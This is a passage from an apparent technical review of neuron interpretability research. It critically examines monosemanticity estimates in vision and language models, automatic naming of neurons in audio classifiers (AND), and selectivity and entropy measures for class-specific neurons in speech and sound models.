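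They also found more concepts in deeper networks. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But a layer can match more concepts because it has more units, and VGG-16's last convolutional layer, for instance, has 512 units to AlexNet's 256. The figures therefore don't show that a typical unit is easier to interpret in a deeper network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) bases the conclusion in its title on human ratings of units.

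Atkinson and Feucht report that explanation scores in OpenAI's 2023 study of language models fell sharply for larger models, and OpenAI suggests that the later layers of larger models may be harder to explain. GPT2-small also has a higher share of universal neurons than GPT2-medium. But Pythia-160M is smaller than GPT2-medium and has almost the same share, so size can't be the only reason the shares differ.

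This evidence gives little reason to expect that making networks larger will by itself make individual neurons easier to understand. It doesn't show that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons, however, because their neurons may represent narrower or more abstract concepts that are harder to name.

### Why the percentages differ so much

The shares below range from under 1% to 76%, but each is the answer to a different question.

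| Network | Study | What a neuron had to do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolution layer | Bau and colleagues | Raters agree with a person's description of most of its top image regions | 76% |
| GPT-2 XL | Bills and colleagues | Predictions from GPT-4's explanation have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its activations | 0.6% |
| GPT2-medium | Gurnee and colleagues | Excess correlation above 0.5 with neurons in other models | 1.3% |
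| GPT2-small | Gurnee and colleagues | The same | 4.2% |

The AlexNet figure is high partly because the raters saw only the strongest activations, and a description had to fit most of them, not all. For GPT-2 XL, the explanation also had to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token. A neuron could easily pass the AlexNet test and fail the GPT-2 one. The networks differ too, so we can't attribute the gap solely to the difference between images and text.

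The number of neurons counted as interpretable also depends on how much effort goes into describing each one. Choi and colleagues show five automatically generated descriptions of one Llama neuron. Four scored between 0.01 and 0.28, while the fifth, "word fragments" containing "ab", scored 0.86. The neuron would have looked uninterpretable if only the first four had been generated.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings different ways of scoring explanations into one framework and adds basic checks on the scores. Human judgement remains a useful comparison, but it is expensive. The crowdsourced evaluation in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) covers only a few models and layers because of limited time and budget.

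To count monosemantic neurons in the strict sense, a study would need to sample neurons at random, use texts or images from the whole activation range, search for second meanings as well as a first, and compare the neurons with random directions. Network Dissection and the universal-neuron study include the comparison with random directions, and Huang and colleagues test weak activations, but none of these studies does all four.

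## Automatic naming of neurons in sound classifiers

Automatic naming reached audio later than images and text. Most language models can read the text that activates a neuron but can't process audio. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) address this with Audio Network Dissection (*AND*), which uses one model to describe each recording in words and another to look for what the descriptions share. They present it as the first method of its kind for acoustic models.

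They applied the naming method to two sound classifiers: AST, the spectrogram transformer, which was trained with labels, and BEATs, a self-supervised model that learned by predicting masked parts of recordings. They tested two versions of BEATs. For the fine-tuned version, they trained the whole network further on labelled sounds. For the frozen version, they trained only the last layer on labels, so the hidden neurons did not change after self-supervised training.

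### From sound clips to a name

AND names neurons with the help of the everyday sounds in ESC-50:

1. SALMONN, a model that takes in audio and writes text, captions every clip in several sentences.
2. For a given neuron, the researchers take the five clips with the highest activations and the five with the lowest.
3. Llama-2-chat-13B, a language model, summarises what the five high captions have in common, and does the same for the five low ones.
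4. The program deletes any statement from the first summary that closely resembles one in the second.
5. It then extracts words from what remains, using their part of speech, and drops those that have nothing to do with sound.

The fourth step removes properties that don't distinguish the two groups. For one AST neuron, both summaries mentioned a lack of background noise, so this step deleted that phrase.

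"Neuron" here means any output of the network's linear layers, the steps that compute weighted sums, which is broader than the usual meaning. The counts in *AND* add up to 55,346 neurons for AST. That total would match 12 transformer blocks, each with 3,072 values in its MLP block and two sets of 768 that are added to the residual stream, plus 50 output neurons. If that breakdown is right, a third of the hidden "neurons" are values about to be added to the residual stream, which in theory has no privileged basis. Taken literally, the definition also means that the 3,072 values come from before the nonlinearity.

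The summaries for two randomly chosen AST neurons serve as examples. The top clips for the first neuron were church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door and two recordings of clapping. Its summary mentions a bell, an alarm, clapping and a frog, so the captioning model probably mislabelled the door as a frog. It also describes the clips as loud, clear and well recorded, and suggests using them in video games. The top clips for the second neuron were three of breaking glass, one of water drops and one of a mouse click. Its summary describes them as loud, mostly high-pitched and short, which might well be what the neuron detects, but it also mentions that three of the recordings are in mono.

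### How well the names fit

It is hard to check the name of a hidden neuron because nobody knows the right answer. Each of the 50 output neurons, however, stands for a known class. Wu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a class name for each output neuron and counted how often the choice was right:

| How the method chose a class name | AST | BEATs, fine-tuned | BEATs, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
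| Compare captions with class names | 100% | 76% | 58% |
| Compare the audio itself with class names | 96% | 74% | 46% |
| Ask Llama to pick a class from the list | 72% | 52% | 16% |

The first method measures how closely every caption matches each class name, then picks the class whose matches across the clips are most similar to the neuron's activations. The table gives each model's best score from five ways of measuring that similarity. For AST, the method scored between 2%, the level expected from guessing among 50 classes, and 100%, depending on the measure. With cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, it scored 80% for AST, 76% for fine-tuned BEATs and 58% for frozen BEATs, which removes most of the gap between AST and fine-tuned BEATs.

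Some of the errors may come from the classifier rather than the naming method. If a network often confuses hens with crows, the clips that most strongly activate its "crow" neuron could be recordings of hens. "Hen" would then be a fair description of what activates the neuron, but the test would count it as wrong.

A more serious limitation is that the 100% result is weak evidence that the descriptions of hidden neurons are accurate. The method that achieved it uses individual captions and a fixed list of names, whereas the free-form descriptions of hidden neurons come from Llama's summaries. The closest test of those summaries is in the third row, where Llama reads a description of the top clips and picks a class. Llama was right for 72% of the output neurons in AST but only 16% in frozen BEATs.

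The researchers themselves listened to the top clips of 120 neurons in the middle layers and rated whether each description fitted most of the clips, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.49, about halfway between neutral and agreement. They also wrote their own descriptions and compared these with the automatic ones. On both measures, summaries with the shared statements removed did best.

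Raters who see only highly activating inputs can't tell whether a description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that their scores don't depend on whether the concept also appears in other inputs. For example, "loud sounds" could perfectly describe five highly activating clips and describe a thousand clips that leave the neuron inactive equally well.

"Loud" is one of the most common words that AND produces, appearing in the descriptions of 22,612 AST neurons (41%). Wu and colleagues checked this word against the recordings and found that the clips that most strongly activated "loud" neurons had larger amplitudes on average. A similar check on "high-pitched" neurons found higher frequencies, though the trend was weaker. They conclude from such words that these models tell sounds apart by combining basic acoustic features rather than by using abstract concepts.

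The words describe the clips, but the conclusion about the models doesn't follow so easily. If the top clips are bells, clapping and a creaking door, a language model asked for a common property can name little except loudness. It might well produce the same description for five clips chosen at random. Descriptions of random sets would show how often "loud" comes from the neuron and how often it comes from the way the summaries are written.

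### A test for "uninterpretable" neurons

To estimate how many neurons respond to clips with nothing in common, Wu and colleagues split the ESC-50 captions into sentences and sorted them into 11 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. One cluster contains words about ringing, bells and alarm clocks, and another contains words about engines and motorcycles. A caption belongs to every cluster that contains at least one of its sentences. A neuron counts as interpretable if enough of its top five captions belong to the same cluster. Otherwise it counts as uninterpretable.

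The share of uninterpretable neurons fell from the shallow blocks to the deep ones in AST but stayed about level in frozen BEATs. Both patterns held whether the researchers required three, four or five of the five captions to agree, though the percentages changed. They also held with the top 10 or top 20 clips.

The main text and the appendix pseudocode don't match, so it is not entirely clear which rule they ran. In the text, a threshold of four means that four of the five captions share a cluster. The pseudocode instead counts the cluster entries common to all five captions, including repeats, and requires at least four, so every caption would need at least four sentences in matching clusters.

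The thresholds suggest that they ran the version in the text. With the top 20 clips, the highest threshold was 20. The captions contained 9,855 sentences, about five per clip, so hardly any caption could share 20 entries with the others. Otherwise, nearly every neuron in every layer would have failed, and there would have been no trend to report.

### How often random clips would pass

Eleven clusters is a coarse division of everyday sound, so clips with no real connection will sometimes share one. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all captions belong to a given cluster. If we pick five clips at random, the probability that at least four of them belong to it is

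$$q = 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

With $p = 0.4$, this is 8.7%. If all 11 clusters were that large and captions joined them independently, the probability that at least one cluster contained four of the clips would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.087)^{11} \approx 63\%$$

The real clusters are smaller. The counts in *AND* range from 43 to 891 captions per cluster, with an average of 381, or 19% of the 2,000 clips. Using each cluster's own size in the formula lowers the chance of a pass to about 25%, most of which comes from the two clusters with 819 and 891 captions. Assuming that the clusters are independent makes little difference, because however much they overlap, the true figure must lie between 13%, the probability for the largest cluster alone, and 27%, the sum over all 11.

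The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Top clips | Captions that must share a cluster | Random sets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.2% |

If neurons' top clips were picked at random, 73% of neurons would still appear interpretable at a threshold of three, and 25% at a threshold of four. We can correct for this by assuming that a share $s$ of neurons have top clips that really belong together and always pass, while the rest pass at the random rate. If the test with a threshold of four labels a share $u$ of neurons as uninterpretable, then $u = 0.75(1 - s)$. For a layer where $u$ is 45%, this means 40% of neurons have top clips with a real common property, rather than the 55% that passed.

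The trends across layers are more reliable than the percentages. Every layer of both models was tested with the same captions and clusters, so chance would raise the pass rate equally in all of them and could not by itself produce the decline in AST. The results with 20 clips are the most convincing because random sets of that size almost never pass.

Still, random clips are a lenient baseline, because the top sounds for a random mixture of AST neurons would probably also resemble one another, as the top sentences for random directions in BERT did. A harder test would rotate the axes, as Network Dissection did for images, and count how many of the new axes pass.

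The results on music show how much depends on the captions. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on GTZAN, a collection of music in ten genres. With a threshold of four, no more than 20% of neurons were uninterpretable. They attribute this to the dataset being simpler, but captions of music are also likely to resemble one another more than captions of barks, rain and engines do. If one cluster contained 90% of the music captions, 92% of random five-clip sets would pass at a threshold of four, leaving only 8% of neurons uninterpretable. At a threshold of five, 59% would pass. Similar captions would also explain why the difference between the models became clearer at five, where AST again grew more concentrated with depth and frozen BEATs stayed diverse.

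### Does self-supervision make neurons polysemantic?

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues conclude from these trends that supervised training gradually narrows what neurons respond to, while self-supervised learning encourages polysemantic neurons. On the project page for *AND*, they write more cautiously that the level share in frozen BEATs "may be attributed" to self-supervised pretraining.

The cautious version fits the evidence better. Training on the ESC-50 classes updated all of AST's layers, and the test then used ESC-50 sounds. Such training would tend to make deep neurons respond to clips from one class, whose captions are likely to share a cluster. The hidden neurons of frozen BEATs were not trained on those classes. The comparison may therefore show only that training on a set of labels aligns neurons with those labels. Comparing the two versions of BEATs is fairer because both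 started from the same pretrained network, but it measures the effect of fine-tuning rather than of self-supervision.

"Uninterpretable" doesn't mean the same thing as "polysemantic", although the researchers use both words for the same percentages. A neuron that responds to sounds repeating about three times a second might have a woodpecker, a helicopter and someone knocking on a door among its top clips. It has one clear role, but it fails the test if the captions name the sources and leave out the rhythm. The test can also make the opposite error. A neuron that responds to church bells and alarm clocks passes easily, since one cluster covers both. The test uses only five clips, or 0.25% of the collection, so it ignores weaker activations, as do other tests based on top examples.

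Kawamura and colleagues later reported contrary evidence on self-supervision. They found about twice as many class-specific neurons in a self-supervised audio model as in a supervised one, though they used a different measure.

### Removing neurons by name

If the names are right, removing the neurons named for a class should harm the network's recognition of that class more than of others. Wu and colleagues tried this as a form of machine unlearning, or making a trained model lose a chosen ability. For each ESC-50 class, they set the associated neurons to zero and measured how the network's confidence in the correct class changed. They compared several ways of selecting the neurons and found that using words extracted from the summaries worked best for middle layers.

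For AST, the average loss of confidence was:

| Neurons removed | Loss on the target class | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Those named for the class | 10.73 | 6.83 |
| Random neurons | about 13.5 | about 13.5 |

Removing neurons by name affected the target class more than the other classes, which lost only 64% as much. Removing random neurons produced no such difference, so the names carry some information about what the neurons do.

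But removing random neurons also reduced confidence in the target class more than removing the neurons named for it. If AST recognised the class mainly through the named neurons, removing them should have had the larger effect. Perhaps the random sets included more neurons from layers where damage spreads easily. Many neurons may also contribute to each class without being named for it. In either case, the experiment doesn't show that AST depends on the named neurons in particular.

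In frozen BEATs, the losses on the target class and on the other classes differed by only 0.10. This small difference is consistent with the poor naming accuracy for that model's output neurons, but we can't tell from it whether the names were wrong or the information about each class was spread across too many neurons.

In one example from fine-tuned BEATs, removing the neurons associated with "water drops" also lowered confidence on toilet flushes and pouring water, and affected unrelated sounds less. This is a poor result for anyone who wants the model to forget only water drops, but it is weaker evidence against monosemanticity, because the neurons may respond to the sound of water in general. But the researchers removed the neurons as a group, so each one might instead represent a narrower sound.

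### What later audio research has made of the method

Several later studies cite AND or use a similar approach. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) object that AND mainly finds generic acoustic concepts and provides limited evidence that neurons have emotion-specific causal roles. The first objection is consistent with AND describing 41% of AST's neurons as loud. The evidence about emotions is limited partly because Wu and colleagues tested classes of everyday sounds instead.

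Speech causes a different problem, because captions can miss the sound that a feature detects. Aparin and colleagues, who regard their work on Whisper and HuBERT as complementary to AND, also used captions, but to name features from sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. They cut out the moments when a feature was active, joined them into two-second chunks, and gave these to a captioning model. For a feature that detects the vowel "A", the chunks contain different people making that sound, which the model may describe as several people in conversation. A person listening to the same clips, as Reid did with Whisper, would probably hear the vowel. AND's captions would probably miss most of the phoneme neurons in Reid's table for similar reasons.

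How a neuron's activations over a clip are combined into a single score also matters. Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, name features in Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, with another combination of captions and summaries. They multiply a feature's mean activation in a clip by the fraction of positions where it is active, so that one brief spike can't make a clip look representative. Measured against the labels of a sound collection, the resulting names had an F1 score (which balances wrong names against missed ones) of 0.60, compared with 0.42 when the mean was used alone.

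Faisal and colleagues also had experts rate names for the model's original activations, and these averaged only 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 5. Names for sparse autoencoder features, chosen from those with the most coherent clips, averaged 4.29. So captions and summaries can produce names that experts accept, and poor names aren't always caused by the captioning model. But the original activations came from the residual stream, so we can't infer from their low rating how well the method would name MLP neurons.

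It is still unclear whether audio models can describe features as reliably as language models do for text. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says they can't yet, and a more recent measurement supports this. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests automatic labels on examples that weren't used to write them. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a label ranks an activating example above a non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one layer, labels scored 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features, and 0.558 for features that respond to both. Held-out tests like this would be a useful addition to AND, which judged its descriptions of hidden neurons on the same clips used to produce them.

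An alternative is to match neurons to symbolic concepts and test each match statistically. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) applies this method to the 32 neurons in the final hidden layer of classifiers for musical genres and instruments. Several neurons matched meaningful concepts, and most of the confirmed pairs passed a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether activations tend to rank higher in one group of clips than in another. Passing the test rules out many accidental matches, but it doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, because a neuron that responds more strongly to one concept may also respond to others.

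## Selectivity statistics on labelled speech, music and everyday sounds

Without captions, researchers can search recordings that people have already labelled for neurons that are more active on one class than on the others. This approach suits phonemes, voices and musical notes, and it can use every recording instead of the top five. But it measures selectivity rather than monosemanticity, and it can only find concepts that the labels cover.

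### Phones, gender and pitch in a speech model

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, looked for neurons that reflect three properties of speech: the type of phone, the speaker's gender, and the pitch of the voice. They mainly studied MelHuBERT, a self-supervised speech model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP block, and used recordings in which every short frame has a label for its phone. For phones, the method works like this:

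1. In each frame, rank a layer's neurons by the absolute value of their activation and count the top 1% (about 31 neurons) as active.
2. For each phone, find the neurons that are active in more than 1% of its frames. Since 1% of neurons are active in every frame, 1% is the rate to expect by chance.
3. Divide the phones into 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 unvoiced consonants. For each group, keep the neurons that are above chance for at least 80% of its phones.
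4. Remove every neuron that qualifies for more than one group.

The remaining neurons are "group neurons", and the group neurons from all three groups together make up the "property neurons" for phones. For gender, the researchers compared frames spoken by men with frames spoken by women. A "female" neuron must be above chance for at least 80% of phones when women say them, so a neuron for a single vowel isn't counted as a neuron for gender. For pitch, they used three ranges, divided at about 129 and 180 Hz.

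Removing shared neurons can still leave neurons that respond to phones from several groups. To qualify for a consonant group, a neuron must be above chance for at least 12 of the 15 voiced consonants or 8 of the 9 unvoiced ones. A neuron that is above chance for all the vowels, 11 voiced consonants and 7 unvoiced ones therefore still counts as specific to vowels, even though it is above chance for 33 of the 39 phones. Activity in only 1.1% of a phone's frames is enough to be above chance.

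Activity patterns follow phonetics. Lin and colleagues listed the neurons that were active above chance for each phone, then mapped the phones so that those with similar lists were close together. The nasals ended up near each other, and sounds such as "w" and "l" fell between the vowels and the other consonants. Phone types were most distinct in the eighth layer, while gender and pitch were most distinct in the first two layers and the last.

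The number of property neurons also varied by layer. The middle layers had far fewer for gender and pitch, and the early layers had many more than the last layer. Even in the first layer, the neurons for all three properties together made up only a small part of the 3,072. Some neurons belonged to more than one property, most often gender and pitch. Women's voices are higher on average, so a neuron that responds to high voices could count towards both properties while representing one concept.

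The strongest evidence for the gender neurons comes from an editing experiment on a version of the model trained further to identify speakers. Zeroing the outgoing weights of the "male" neurons raised the error rate by 22.43 points for men and 2.24 for women. Doing the same to the "female" neurons raised it by 18.58 points for women and 4.1 for men. The test covered only speaker identification, so the same neurons could also help with something unrelated to voices.

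Lin and colleagues also removed about 80% of the model's neurons and trained the rest further. The smaller model was better at recognising phones, identifying speakers and reconstructing pitch when they kept the property neurons than when they kept the neurons with the largest weights. Property neurons therefore help the model perform these tasks, but a neuron with several meanings could help just as much.

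### Speaker neurons found without labels

Lin, Cheng and colleagues replaced the labels with clusters in a sequel, *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025). They sorted frames into three clusters using the model's ninth-layer features, and recordings into two using i-vectors, which summarise a voice numerically and need no labels. The frame clusters roughly separated vowels from consonants, with a mixed cluster in between. The voice clusters closely matched gender, with one 97% male and the other 90% female.

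They then cut each model to about a quarter of its MLP neurons in a single step and tested how often it identified the speaker correctly:

| Neurons kept | MelHuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.96% | 75.18% |
| Those with the largest weights | 54.08% | 63.42% |
| Property neurons found with labels | 58.27% | 66.05% |
| Neurons found with clusters | 62.96% | 70.67% |

Keeping the cluster neurons prevented most of the loss. It also helped with a task other than speaker identification, raising MelHuBERT's accuracy at classifying what a speaker wants done from 67.65% to 82.64%, above the full model's 72.24%. When the researchers removed neurons gradually and trained the model between steps, keeping the cluster neurons raised speaker identification by only one or two points.

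The researchers used a few broad clusters because the method finds fewer neurons as the number of classes grows. With 39 or 100 frame clusters, it found few neurons outside the first and last layers. Speaker identification accuracy after gradual pruning fell to about 50% and 49% respectively, below the 51% from keeping the largest weights.

Removing shared neurons explains part of this. Suppose a neuron that is above chance for one class has an independent 20% probability of being above chance for each other class. The probability that it is kept is 64% with two other classes ($0.8^2$), but only 0.02% with 38 ($0.8^{38}$). A low count of neurons for individual phones could therefore reflect the number of phones rather than anything about the network.

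### How the entropy score works

An entropy score avoids this problem because it doesn't reject a neuron for responding to a second class. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced such a score to find text-model neurons that respond selectively to particular languages. Kawamura and colleagues adapted it for audio and called it Audio Activation Probability Entropy (AAPE).

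Let $P^{(c)}$ be the proportion of clips in class $c$ on which a neuron has an activation above zero. AAPE divides each proportion by their sum and calculates the entropy of the result:

$$\tilde{P}^{(c)} = \frac{P^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} P^{(c')}}, \qquad \text{AAPE} = -\sum_{c} \tilde{P}^{(c)} \log \tilde{P}^{(c)}$$

If all classes have the same number of clips, as in ESC-50, $\tilde{P}^{(c)}$ is the neuron's precision for class $c$, the share of its firings that fall on that class. With 50 classes, entropy ranges from 0, when the neuron fires on only one class, to $\log 50 = 3.91$, when it fires equally often on all of them.

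Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of the clips in one class and 10% of the clips in each of 49 others. The proportions add up to $0.9 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.8$. The preferred class has a share of $0.9/5.8 = 0.155$, and each of the others has $0.1/5.8 = 0.017$. The entropy is

$$-0.155 \log 0.155 - 49 \times 0.017 \log 0.017 \approx 3.72$$

This is close to the maximum even though the neuron is nine times as likely to fire on its preferred class as on any other. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of classes that would produce the same score if the neuron fired on them equally often and on nothing else:

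| How a neuron fires across 50 classes | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| On 90% of one class and 10% of each other class | 3.72 | 41 |
| On 50% of each of 20 classes, never on the rest | 3.00 | 20 |
| On 90% of one class and 1% of each other class | 2.02 | 7.5 |
| On 90% of each of two classes, never on the rest | 0.69 | 2 |

A neuron that fires on two unrelated classes counts as more specific under AAPE than one that strongly prefers a single class but occasionally fires on others. Low entropy means that a neuron responds to only a few classes, but those classes may not share a concept. AAPE also counts weak and strong activations equally, so a neuron that is slightly positive on every clip but ten times as active on sirens would get the maximum entropy.

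To turn the scores into a list of class-specific neurons, Kawamura and colleagues applied three filters:

1. Drop the 5% of neurons that are least active.
2. Of the rest, keep those with the lowest entropy. The cut was 2% for two collections of everyday sounds and 1% for the other collections.
3. Assign neurons to a class if their activation probability for it is in the top 5%.

According to *Language Arithmetics* (2025), the text method starts with a stricter filter, which keeps a neuron only if its activation probability for at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile. The filter matters because rarely active neurons can have low entropies by chance. A neuron that fires on only three clips can't have an entropy above $\log 3 = 1.10$, whatever those clips contain. AAPE relies on its third filter to remove such neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language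 Models* (2025) describes the text method as highly dependent on its thresholds, and AAPE has similar ones.

### Class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model

Kawamura and colleagues applied AAPE to M2D (Masked Modeling Duo), a self-supervised model that learned by predicting masked parts of sounds. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They compared it with a supervised model of the same architecture, trained from random weights on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled YouTube clips.

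Both models were tested on eight collections in which most clips contain one sound source. Coverage is the share of classes with at least one class-specific neuron.

| Collection | Classes | M2D: neurons per class | M2D: coverage | Supervised: neurons per class | Supervised: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 50 everyday sounds | 37.9 | 98% | 24.7 | 94% |
| GISE-51 | 51 everyday sounds | 42.3 | 100% | 23.4 | 80% |
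| VoxForge | 6 languages | 199.2 | 100% | 106.7 | 100% |
| VoxCeleb1 | Speakers' gender and nationality | 28.7 | 100% | 8.4 | 49% |
| CREMA-D | Acted emotions | 172.0 | 100% | 98.7 | 100% |
| GTZAN | 10 musical genres | 70.2 | 100% | 48.1 | 75% |
| Surge | 9 octaves of synthesizer notes | 164.9 | 100% | 81.7 | 100% |
| NSynth | Instrument families or octaves | 98.5 | 100% | 49.7 | 100% |
| Average | | 101.7 | 100% | 55.2 | 87% |

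M2D's average coverage rounds to 100%, but one ESC-50 class had no class-specific neuron. Kawamura and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training encourages a comprehensive set of class-specific neurons, while supervised training may hinder the development of neurons for classes outside its fixed list.

A percentile cutoff, however, selects neurons from any network, even if none of them is selective. Keeping the lowest 2% of M2D's entropies gives about 737 neurons, and keeping the lowest 1% gives about 369. A network of the same size with random weights would give just as many. The researchers didn't test an untrained network, so we don't know how many neurons per class to expect without any learning.

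High coverage is also easy to reach. ESC-50 has about 38 neurons per class on average, so even random assignment would give almost every class at least one. Low coverage is more informative. In the supervised model, about half of the VoxCeleb1 classes had no selected neurons, so the neurons' preferences must have clustered in the other half.

The neurons can't all be specific to one class either. ESC-50's 50 classes have an average of 37.9 neurons each, which makes 1,895 assignments, but at most 737 different neurons passed the entropy cut. Each neuron therefore belongs to more than 2.5 classes on average. For VoxForge, 1,195 assignments among at most 369 neurons give an average of at least 3.2 of the six languages. The text method also allows sharing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages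 still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, with an average of 1.5 languages each. These are 1% of the model's neurons, the share their cut is set to select.

This arithmetic also affects how to interpret the comparison between the two models. They have the same number of neurons, so the entropy cut keeps the same number in each. M2D can therefore have more neurons per class only if more of the kept neurons pass the last filter or if each is assigned to more classes on average. On VoxForge, the average number of language assignments per kept neuron is 3.2 in M2D and 1.7 in the supervised model. If most of that gap comes from neurons assigned to several languages, M2D's neurons are less specific than the supervised model's. Checking this would require a count of the distinct neurons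 assigned to languages, because the published averages are not enough.

### What the shared neurons respond to

Comparing collections gives better evidence that AAPE finds something real. For a class in one collection and a class in another, Kawamura and colleagues divided the number of neurons that belong to both by the number that belong to at least one. Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 36,864 would share an average of only 0.27 neurons, so substantial overlap is unlikely to be due to chance.

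In M2D, the neurons for female speakers in VoxCeleb1 overlapped mainly with those for female speakers in CREMA-D, and the same was true of male speakers. Because VoxCeleb1 consists of recordings of well-known people and CREMA-D of actors performing emotions, a quirk of one dataset can't explain the match. The supervised model has the same architecture but showed almost no such overlap, so the overlap in M2D must depend on what M2D learned.

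By contrast, neurons for the same octave overlapped between the two collections of synthesizer notes in both models, most strongly for very low and very high notes. Higher notes have their energy in higher frequency bands of the spectrogram, so even an untrained network might show some of this overlap. This makes the missing control more important here than for gender.

The neurons for everyday sounds overlapped less between the two collections, even for classes that were nearly the same in both. "Toilet flush" and "laughter" matched fairly well. But the neurons for "train" had more in common with those for "wind" than with the other collection's neurons for trains, and the neurons for "cough" had more in common with those for "dog". Kawamura and colleagues suggest this is because train recordings often contain wind noise and some coughs sound like barks.

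Within single collections, classical music and jazz shared more neurons than other pairs of genres. In M2D, German overlapped with English, and Spanish, French and Italian overlapped with one another and with Russian. Anger and happiness also overlapped, as did disgust, fear, sadness and neutral speech. The researchers connect these emotion groups with arousal, or how agitated a voice sounds, but call the match partial. Fear fits poorly because psychologists usually count it as a high-arousal emotion, yet it overlapped with sadness and neutral speech.

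These overlaps make many of the class names doubtful. A "train" neuron that also fires on wind could be polysemantic, or it could detect a low, steady rushing noise that both classes contain. Researchers could test the second explanation by checking whether the neuron responds to filtered noise with the same spectrum, which belongs to neither class, but not to the clatter of a train without wind.

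### Switching off the shared neurons

Kawamura and colleagues ran two ablation experiments on M2D, using a simple classifier on its output. They compared ablating the chosen neurons with ablating the same number of random ones.

For music, the researchers zeroed the 26 neurons that classical and jazz have in common. The original model classified both genres with 100% accuracy, and they report no loss for either after the ablation. Accuracy improved for country and pop, which they attribute to the classifier relying less on the removed neurons. Removing random neurons changed nothing. The 26 neurons therefore affect classification, but the result doesn't show that M2D needs them to recognise classical music or jazz. Because accuracy for those genres started at 100%, the ablation could also have weakened the evidence for them without changing how any clip was classified.

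The experiment on emotions went more as expected. Zeroing 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed it only slightly for the others. Zeroing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. This supports a link between the shared neurons and the two emotions, but the experiment was designed to test neurons that belong to at least two classes, so it can't show that any neuron serves one class alone.

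Entropy is also not always a good way to choose neurons for such experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that it mostly failed to isolate emotion-specific neurons in audio-language models, while scores based on differences between classes worked.

### The disagreement over self-supervision

Wu and colleagues concluded in *AND* that self-supervised learning encourages polysemantic neurons, whereas Kawamura and colleagues conclude that it fosters class-specific ones. The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

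| | *AND* | Kawamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised model | BEATs | M2D |
| Supervised model | AST, trained on the ESC-50 classes used in the test | Same architecture as M2D, trained on AudioSet |
| Neuron | Any output of a linear layer | MLP activation after the nonlinearity |
| Evidence | Captions of the five most activating clips | How often the neuron is active on each class |
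| Neurons that pass | As many as meet the condition | A fixed percentage at the entropy cut |

Kawamura and colleagues made the fairer comparison of training methods, because their two models have the same architecture. The two studies' conclusions are compatible, though. Suppose a neuron fires on trains, wind and washing machines and on little else. Its entropy is low, so AAPE can count it as a class-specific neuron for all three. But if its top five captions name three different sources and fall into separate clusters, *AND* would classify it as uninterpretable. A network full of such neurons would look class-specific in one study and polysemantic in the other.

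The arithmetic of the entropy cutoff gives some reason to think that M2D's neurons are more mixed than its counterpart's, which would fit the conclusion in *AND*. To test this, researchers could compare all the entropies in the two models, rather than the lowest 1% or 2%, and count how many classes each neuron prefers. An untrained copy of the same architecture would provide the baseline.

### Music-selective units and an untrained control

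Kim, Kim and Jeong (2024), in *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks*, tested whether supervised training can produce units for a class that is absent from the training data. They removed all clips labelled as music from AudioSet, checked the rest, and removed another 507 that contained unlabelled music. They then trained small convolutional networks to detect sounds in the remaining clips. They also included an untrained network.

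A "unit" in this study is one channel of the last convolution layer, averaged over the whole clip, and each network has 256 of them. Kim and colleagues scored each unit's preference for music with a $t$-statistic:

$$\text{MSI} = \frac{m_{\text{music}} - m_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{music}}^2/n_{\text{music}} + s_{\text{other}}^2/n_{\text{other}}}}$$

Here $m$ is the unit's mean response, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of clips. With thousands of clips, a tiny difference in mean response can produce a high score. For example, if a unit's mean response is 1.03 to 4,000 music clips and 1.00 to 11,000 others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, its score is about 5.4. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a score that high, even though the means differ by only 3%.

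The researchers therefore selected the top 12.5% of units by this score and measured how much more strongly they responded to music on a separate set of clips. The average ratio was 2.07. It was still 1.97 when all clips had the same loudness, so the units weren't simply responding to louder recordings.

On another collection of 165 sounds, the top 12.5% of units had these ratios:

| Network | Response to music divided by response to other sounds |
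|---|---|
| Trained without music | 1.88 |
| Trained with music | 1.61 |
| Untrained | 1.03 |

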